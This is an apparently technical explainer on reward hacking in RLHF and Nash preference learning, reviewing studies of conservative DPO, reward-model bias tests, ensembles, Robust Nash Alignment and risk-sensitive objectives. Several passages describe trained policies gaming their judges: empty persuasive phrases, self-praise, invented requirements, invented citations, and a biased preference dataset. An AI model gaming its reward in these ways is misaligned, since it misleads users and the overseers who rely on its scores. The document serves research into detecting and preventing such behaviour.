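*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, June 2026) reports that keeping the policy close to familiar text before optimising a learned reward made reward hacking worse. Developers might hope that this step would avoid shared errors. "Pessimism" here means a strong pull towards the reference policy in DPO, not a penalty on uncertain rewards.

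The researchers trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO on UltraFeedback, using τ = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version further on school maths problems, with the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward models as the reward. To measure damage, they divided the learned reward and the actual accuracy by their starting values, then added up how far the reward exceeded the accuracy. The damage rose with τ, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

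They argue that conservative training makes responses less varied, which leaves the policy in a narrow region where the reward models disagree and are easy to exploit. Their measurements give this explanation little support. Before the second stage, the three policies had almost the same entropy (a measure of variety), at about 0.81 to 0.82. The derivation in their appendix implies that entropy rises with τ, although they use it to argue the opposite. Disagreement did increase, but only from 1.80 to 2.09.

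The damage measure is also sensitive to an arbitrary constant, because it divides each reward by its starting value and a Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero. In the least conservative run, the difference between the two normalised rewards reached about −3 million, which suggests that one of the starting values was almost zero. The measure counts only positive differences, so it leaves out most of training, when the difference was negative.

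The design doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage either, because the second-stage penalty also grew with τ. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three values of τ and one model family. With three values, a perfect increasing order would occur by chance one time in six. A convincing test would hold the second-stage penalty fixed and repeat each run several times. For now, the result is reason enough to check conservatively trained policies as carefully as others, but it doesn't justify weakening the KL penalty.

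### Testing known biases

The easiest check, which needs no labels, is to track the length of responses, the share that contain lists, the amount of copied text and the frequency of numbers, and compare these with the same measurements for the preferred responses in the training data.

The developer can check whether a shift reflects a bias by using pairs of responses that differ in one trait. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait. The researchers then tested four reward models, two based on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the same preference data.

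On average, these models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15% for lists. People often liked the lists too, which is another reason not to count every increase in lists as reward hacking. Commercial models used as judges preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing the reward models with such a judge could therefore make the bias toward flattery worse.

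This test takes 300 human judgements per trait and has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The same approach can also partly correct the biases it finds. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated response loses, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The main limitation is that the test can only check for biases that somebody has already thought of.

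### Measuring correlation on optimised responses

The correlation between members' errors, measured on ordinary responses, can miss a shared bias that later dominates. Suppose every member overrates lists by two points, and each member's own errors have variance 1. If 1% of responses are lists, the shared bias adds only 0.04 to the variance, and the correlation is about 0.04. If optimisation raises the share of lists to half, the correlation is 0.5. If every response becomes a list, the correlation falls back to zero, because the bias is then the same for every response. The sample should therefore mix responses from the reference policy with responses from the optimised one.

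For each pair of responses, an ensemble member's error is its predicted probability that one response is preferred, minus the share of labellers who preferred that response. In Kohli's data, the estimated number of effective votes settled after about 200 items. Two separate groups of three labellers can act as the two outside judges, which requires 1,200 labels for 200 pairs. This method still misses biases that both groups share.

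Labelling pairs on which all members confidently agree is also worthwhile, because selecting pairs by disagreement would skip them. With 200 such pairs, an error rate of 9% has a standard error of two percentage points.

When outside scores are easy to get, such as from a stronger judge, a developer can also estimate the damage before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the gold rewards of samples from the reference policy, weighting each sample by exp(r/τ) from the first section. Their estimates usually stabilized with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt. A small τ requires more responses because a few high-scoring ones then receive nearly all the weight.

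### Varying the ensemble

Building the members on different base models gives up the savings from shared heads. The evidence above suggests that varying the base model reveals more errors than varying only the fine-tuning seed, but that a fourth or fifth base model adds little. With c = 0.4, three members give 1.67 effective votes and five give 1.92.

Using new base models doesn't correct a bias in the preference data. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the policy that wrote the responses being compared introduced a bias into the preference dataset. A reward model trained on this dataset scored biased responses higher 76.9% of the time on new prompts. Any ensemble member trained on those comparisons could learn the same bias, so some comparisons should use responses from a different policy.

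Giving each member separate data makes every member less accurate, because splitting 60,000 comparisons among five members leaves only 12,000 for each. Splitting the comparisons by labeller group can reveal one group's habits, but the members will then also disagree where people's preferences really differ, which is no reason for a penalty. A less demanding compromise is to train one additional model on a different base and different labellers' data, and use it only for checking.

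### Collecting new labels where the policy has moved

Iterated RLHF, which collects new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, can both detect and correct a shared error. It also takes the most resources of these options, because every ensemble member must be retrained in each round. Responses with high scores, little disagreement among the members and unusual features deserve priority for comparison.

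In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, rewarding answers that a judge model considered correct. After long training, the trained model learned to persuade the judge with empty phrases and repeated answers. Averaging the judgements of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed while the reward kept rising.

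When a single judge saw the true answer on 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This is a favourable case because maths answers are easy to verify. For open-ended text, the outside information usually comes from people, who can share the models' errors. If labellers also trust a confident answer with an invented citation, collecting more of their labels will strengthen the error, so the developer needs someone to check the citation.

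## Handling uncertainty in the preference game

Munos and colleagues hope that Nash learning can avoid reward hacking, but a preference model has exploitable errors too. The game limits how much a policy can gain from some of these errors, but the policy can exploit others just as it can exploit errors in a reward model's scores.

### What bounded win rates and a moving opponent prevent

A reward model can overrate a response by any amount, while a predicted win rate can be too high by at most 1. The bound on win rates rules out catastrophic Goodhart, where a policy earns an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from μ. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with a KL divergence of K from μ can raise its average win rate against a fixed opponent by at most √(K/2). This limit is 8 percentage points at 0.013 nats and 50 points at 0.5 nats, enough to go from an even split to winning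 every comparison. Trained policies often diverge from μ by much more than 0.5 nats.

An opponent that changes during training removes strategies that work only against one kind of text. If an answer wins because it exposes a pattern in the starting model's text, it stops winning once the opponent no longer produces that pattern.

Nash learning does not remove a preference-model error that favours the same kind of answer against every opponent. Suppose a preference model wrongly prefers an answer with an invented citation to an otherwise equal answer without one 60% of the time. The reference policy μ invents a citation once in 10,000 answers. Whatever mixture the opponent plays, inventing a citation raises the predicted win rate by 0.1, so the penalised Nash policy multiplies the odds of inventing one by e^(0.1/τ). At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used, the factor is about 268,000,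 and the policy invents a citation in 96% of its answers. The opponent does the same, so the self-play win rate stays at 50% and does not reveal the error.

### Policies that fool pairwise judges

In an experiment close to this case, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy against judges that compare two answers. Each answer's reward was its win rate against the policy's other answers to the same prompt, a form of self-play. By default, training used no KL penalty. The judges were Qwen3-8B models fine-tuned on the verdicts of a larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. On test pairs, they agreed with the gold judge 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it.

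That accuracy did not prevent reward hacking. Training against the judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking, as measured by the gold judge. The policy trained against the reasoning judge received high scores from the gold judge and scored 90.8% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3 model. But it achieved these scores with text aimed at the judge, such as praise for its own answer and made-up requirements that the answer happened to meet. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, tended to treat the made-up requirements as the user's. The reasoning judge's apparent advantage, described in the first section, is therefore partly due to the policy learning to write text that the gold judge also overrated.

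Judges that scored one answer at a time led to the same pattern, so pairwise comparison neither caused nor fixed the problem. The self-play policy of Munos and colleagues showed a milder version.

An ensemble can flag some of these errors. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts, with labels from a language model. On held-out comparisons, the ensemble's average prediction matched the label 92.0% of the time in the tenth of cases where its members disagreed least, and 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most. Picking the comparisons with average predictions closest to 50% found errors slightly better than using disagreement, although an error on a near-tie usually matters less.

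They then trained two policies to search for errors. A Leader is trained to write an answer that keeps the ensemble's disagreement low, and a Follower reads that answer and is trained to write a second one that makes the disagreement as high as possible. Of the trained pair's comparisons, 9.6% were both above a fixed disagreement threshold and wrongly predicted, compared with 4.4% for the untrained pair.

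A developer who pays per label would have found more errors for the same money by labelling random comparisons from the untrained policies than by labelling the trained pair's comparisons above the threshold. The error rates were 34.3% and 29.7% respectively. However, the errors from the untrained policies may not be the ones that an optimised policy would exploit.

The Leader's answers also won 54.9% of comparisons against those of a policy trained with Nash-MD, even though the Leader had only learned to avoid disagreement. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained briefly. The comparison left out the starting model, so the result could mean that the Leader improved or that Nash-MD training made the other policy worse.

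Formenti and colleagues also argue that preference models may be easier to exploit than reward models, because they pool less information across pairs. If scores exist and every pair among K responses has the same number of labels, the upper bound on the largest error is of order √K times greater for a preference model with no built-in structure than for a reward model. With 16 responses and 1,000 labels per pair, the bounds at 90% confidence are about 6.2 percentage points for the preference model and 2.6 for the reward model. Comparing the largest errors is more relevant than comparing average errors, because optimisation tends to exploit the largest ones. But this comparison assumes that scores exist, which favours the reward model.

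### A narrow majority that may be wrong

Sampling error can completely change the Nash policy even when the preference model has no exploitable flaw. Suppose the model predicts that y1 beats y2 53% of the time, while y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1 80% of the time each. The unpenalised Nash policy then gives y1 and y2 47.6% each and y3 4.8%.

Suppose people actually prefer y1 to y2 only 47% of the time. Then y2 beats both of the other responses, and the Nash policy always gives y2. Errors of this size are hard to avoid. Even with 1,000 labels on the pair, an observed 53% is only 1.9 standard errors from an even split.

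The policy is unstable, but the loss is small. Against a rival that always gives y2, the old policy wins

0.476 × 0.47 + 0.476 × 0.5 + 0.048 × 0.2 = 47.1%.

A policy's true win rate differs from its predicted one by the model's average error on the pairs that the policy and its opponent produce. If no prediction is off by more than ε, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons under the model wins at least 1/2 − ε in reality. Here ε is 0.06, so the guaranteed minimum is 44%. The invented citations are dangerous because the model's error is large on the pairs the policy produces, and an average over ordinary pairs hides that error.

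A KL penalty also reduces the instability. With a uniform μ and τ = 0.05, the same change moves the policy only from 33% y1, 58% y2 and 9% y3 to 26% y1, 70% y2 and 3% y3.

A developer can also hedge by choosing the policy with the best worst-case result. If the labels show only that the first figure lies between 47% and 53%, and the other two are certain, that policy gives y2 95.2% of the time and y3 4.8%. It wins at least 48.6% of the time against any rival, compared with 47.1% for the original policy. But if the true figure is 53%, the hedged policy wins only 48.6% of the time against y1, while the original policy would win half the time.

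### Robust Nash Alignment

In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues turned this kind of hedge into a training method, Robust Nash Alignment. They replace the learned preference model p* with a set of plausible ones. A model p belongs to the set if

Σ KL(p_ij ‖ p*_ij) ≤ ρ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses to a prompt, and each term measures how far one preference has moved, treating it as a biased coin. The method then looks for the policy that solves

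max over π of (min over π' and p of P_τ(π ≻ π')),

where p is the preference model that decides the comparisons. An imaginary adversary thus picks both the rival policy and the least favourable plausible preferences. If the true preferences are in the set, the worst-case value is a minimum that the policy achieves against every rival, apart from the KL terms.

All pairs share the budget ρ, so the adversary can use all of it on one pair. At ρ = 0.2, it can lower a 53% preference to 22%. For three responses with n labels on each pair, a budget of about 3.9/n covers the true preferences roughly 95% of the time, so ρ = 0.2 is appropriate when each pair has only about 20 labels. With 1,000 labels per pair, ρ is about 0.004, and the adversary can still lower 53% to just under 49%.

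Finding the adversary's best move is hard, because the best rival depends on the preferences and the other way round. In general the problem is NP-hard. Ahmed and colleagues therefore let the adversary exceed the budget at a price γ, and study the payoff

P_τ(π ≻ π') + γ · (Σ KL(p_ij ‖ p*_ij) − ρ).

The algorithm updates four players at once. It adjusts the policy π and the multiplier γ to raise the payoff, and the rival π' and the preferences p to lower it. All four updates are optimistic, like those in the fifth section.

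The proof needs γ to stay above a minimum, γ_min, with τ · γ_min at least 1/4. After T updates, the average policy's worst-case value falls short of the best possible by at most ρ · γ_min plus a term of order 1/√T. The ρ · γ_min term does not shrink with training and is at least ρ/(4τ). At τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, it is at least 1, the entire range of a win rate, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.05 at the same τ would require ρ to be at most 0.01.

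Ahmed and colleagues give a further condition under which this term disappears: the best multiplier must lie within the allowed range for every policy and rival. This condition cannot hold as stated. When the rival is identical to the policy, the win rate is 1/2 under any preferences, so the best multiplier is zero, which the range excludes. A weaker condition that covers only the strongest rivals might be enough.

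The cleanest experiment used 60 artificial games, each with one narrow and two wide majorities, as in the example above. When training and testing used the same ρ, the robust policy had a higher worst-case value than ordinary Nash training in every game, by an average of 0.016 at ρ = 0.1, 0.031 at ρ = 0.2 and 0.049 at ρ = 0.4. These runs solved the adversary's problem exactly, so they test the objective but not the four-player approximation. The budgets were also large, and at ρ = 0.2 the adversary can overturn a 75% majority, so part of the gain is protection against much bigger errors than those needed to overturn a 53% majority.

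Policies trained to hedge against too much uncertainty did worse than those from ordinary Nash training. When the true uncertainty was only 0.05, the policy trained at ρ = 0.4 did worse in all 60 games, and the one trained at ρ = 0.2 did worse on average.

In a second test, the policies chose among eight continuations of film reviews, and the preferences came from three simulated groups of annotators. Ahmed and colleagues varied the groups' shares and counted how often the robust policy beat the ordinary one. The robust policy won in at least 76.6% of cases in every setting, but the smallest training budget worked best, and the count doesn't measure the size of each win.

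For summarisation, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PairRM, the preference model whose departures from Bradley-Terry the third section described. Three judges that played no part in training compared the robust policy's summaries with those of Nash-MD on 1,000 posts:

| Training budget | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
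| ρ = 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

Five of the six win rates are clearly above half, and neither budget is better for every judge. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hedging, because the robust method also replaces Nash-MD's mixed opponent with a separately trained rival. A run with the trained rival and no uncertainty about preferences would show how much each change contributes. Ahmed and colleagues caution that their experiments illustrate the method but don't verify any of its guarantees.

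### Spread that more labels would not remove

A policy can be unreliable even when the preference model is exactly right. Suppose answer A wins 55% of the time against every rival answer, while B wins 95% of the time against half of them and 15% against the other half. Both win 55% of the time on average, so they score equally in the ordinary game.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, from May 2026, replaces the average with a measure of risk. One such measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst quarter. By that measure, A scores 55% and B scores 15%. Another is the entropic formula from the section on uncertainty penalties. With τ set to 0.1, that formula gives B a value of 22%.

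The framework can apply risk to four sources of spread. Risk over opponents' responses or over groups of people changes which policy is the equilibrium. Risk over prompts, or over the responses sampled for training, leaves the solution for each prompt unchanged and affects only how training reaches it.

Risk measures are not linear, so the two players' risk-adjusted values no longer add up to a constant. The paper proves that self-play can still train one policy rather than two, because adding a constant to every outcome shifts these measures by the same constant. If the KL penalty is strong enough relative to the distortion that risk introduces, the equilibrium is unique and the current policy converges to it.

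Risk estimates based on a few samples are also biased, and further training does not remove the bias. A second, faster estimate can track the bias and subtract it. In a simulation with 15 samples per estimate, this correction reduced the remaining squared error by a factor of about 50.

The researchers tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for both helpfulness and harm. A response counted as a win only if a language-model judge preferred it and a separate model rated it safer. The table gives the win rate on the worst 12.5% of prompts in each category, for ordinary online IPO and for the best of five risk settings:

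| Prompts | Ordinary | Risk-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.1% ± 12.3 | 37.1% ± 9.5 |
| Helpfulness and safety in conflict | 33.8% ± 9.7 | 40.3% ± 8.9 |
| Severity-3 harms | 57.2% ± 5.7 | 60.9% ± 4.8 |
| Low-severity harms | 50.8% ± 7.0 | 53.6% ± 7.1 |

The gains point in the same direction, but the spreads overlap in every row. Each figure comes from a sample of 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% is about a dozen prompts. On the worst quarter of prompts, the best setting gained 5.0 points on average, while the other four gained between 0.2 and 2.0 and sometimes lost points, as many as 4.7 on low-severity harms. The paper therefore overstates the gains when it calls them consistent. The training also applied risk to opponents, whereas the table measures the worst prompts, so the link between the method and the result is indirect. The paper reports no significant loss in the average preference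 win rate, so there is little downside to trying the method.

Epistemic uncertainty needs a different remedy. More labels would allow a smaller ρ in Robust Nash Alignment but would not change answer B's win rates of 95% and 15%. A risk measure can strongly favor answer A even when the learned win rates are wrong. A developer who worries about both problems can apply the risk measure to each plausible preference model and keep the lowest value, though this means hedging twice.

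### Why a game needs data on rivals

Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons, so it gets no labels for the new text the policy produces. A pessimistic method for the preference game keeps every preference model that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and selects the policy with the highest worst-case win rate across these models and all rival policies. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) develop pessimistic objectives for learned reward and preference models, prove that they are robust to overoptimisation, and derive two practical algorithms, P3O and PRPO.

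When each response has a score, a pessimistic method needs comparisons that cover the responses of one good policy well. It can then find a policy about as good, even if the data contain little information about other text. In a preference game, this coverage isn't enough.

Suppose labellers have compared ten answers with one another many times and found them all tied, but have never compared any of them with an eleventh answer, z. In truth, one of the ten always beats z, and z always beats the other nine. Always giving the answer that beats z is a Nash policy, and the data cover that answer thoroughly, but nothing in the data identifies it. A policy that picks equally among the ten beats z only 10% of the time. The best hedge gives z 44% of the time and divides the rest equally among the ten, which guarantees a win rate of 28%. This problem would not arise if preferences came from scores,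 because ten tied answers would then all have the same chance against z.

The data must therefore cover comparisons between the Nash policy's responses and those of any rival. A bound on the error shows how demanding this is. Let ε be the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from μ, and let D(π) be the average of (π/μ)² over responses from μ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the predicted win rate of π over π' is at most

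ε · √(D(π) · D(π')).

For a reward model, the corresponding bound on the error in a policy's average score is ε · √D(π), which doesn't depend on the rival policy. If ε is 0.01 and D is 25 for both policies, the bound is 0.25 for the game and 0.05 for the score, though the two are in different units.

D is one plus the chi-squared divergence. Like the Rényi divergence in the section on overoptimisation, it can be large even when the KL divergence is modest. Raising the probability of a one-in-10,000 response to 50% adds 3.9 nats of KL divergence but makes D about 2,500. A reward model could be off by one point on that response and still have a root-mean-square error of only 0.01 under μ. Penalising D is therefore a more reliable form of pessimism than penalising the KL divergence, and a small change to the DPO loss can add this penalty.

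That penalty applies only to the developer's own policy, but the Nash guarantee also covers rivals trained without it. One option is to claim a win rate only against rivals with a small D, or a small KL divergence, from μ. If new labels are affordable, the developer can also train a rival against the finished policy and have people compare the two. In the example with eleven answers, that would mean comparing z with each of the other ten, which adds ten pairs to the 45 that labellers had already compared.
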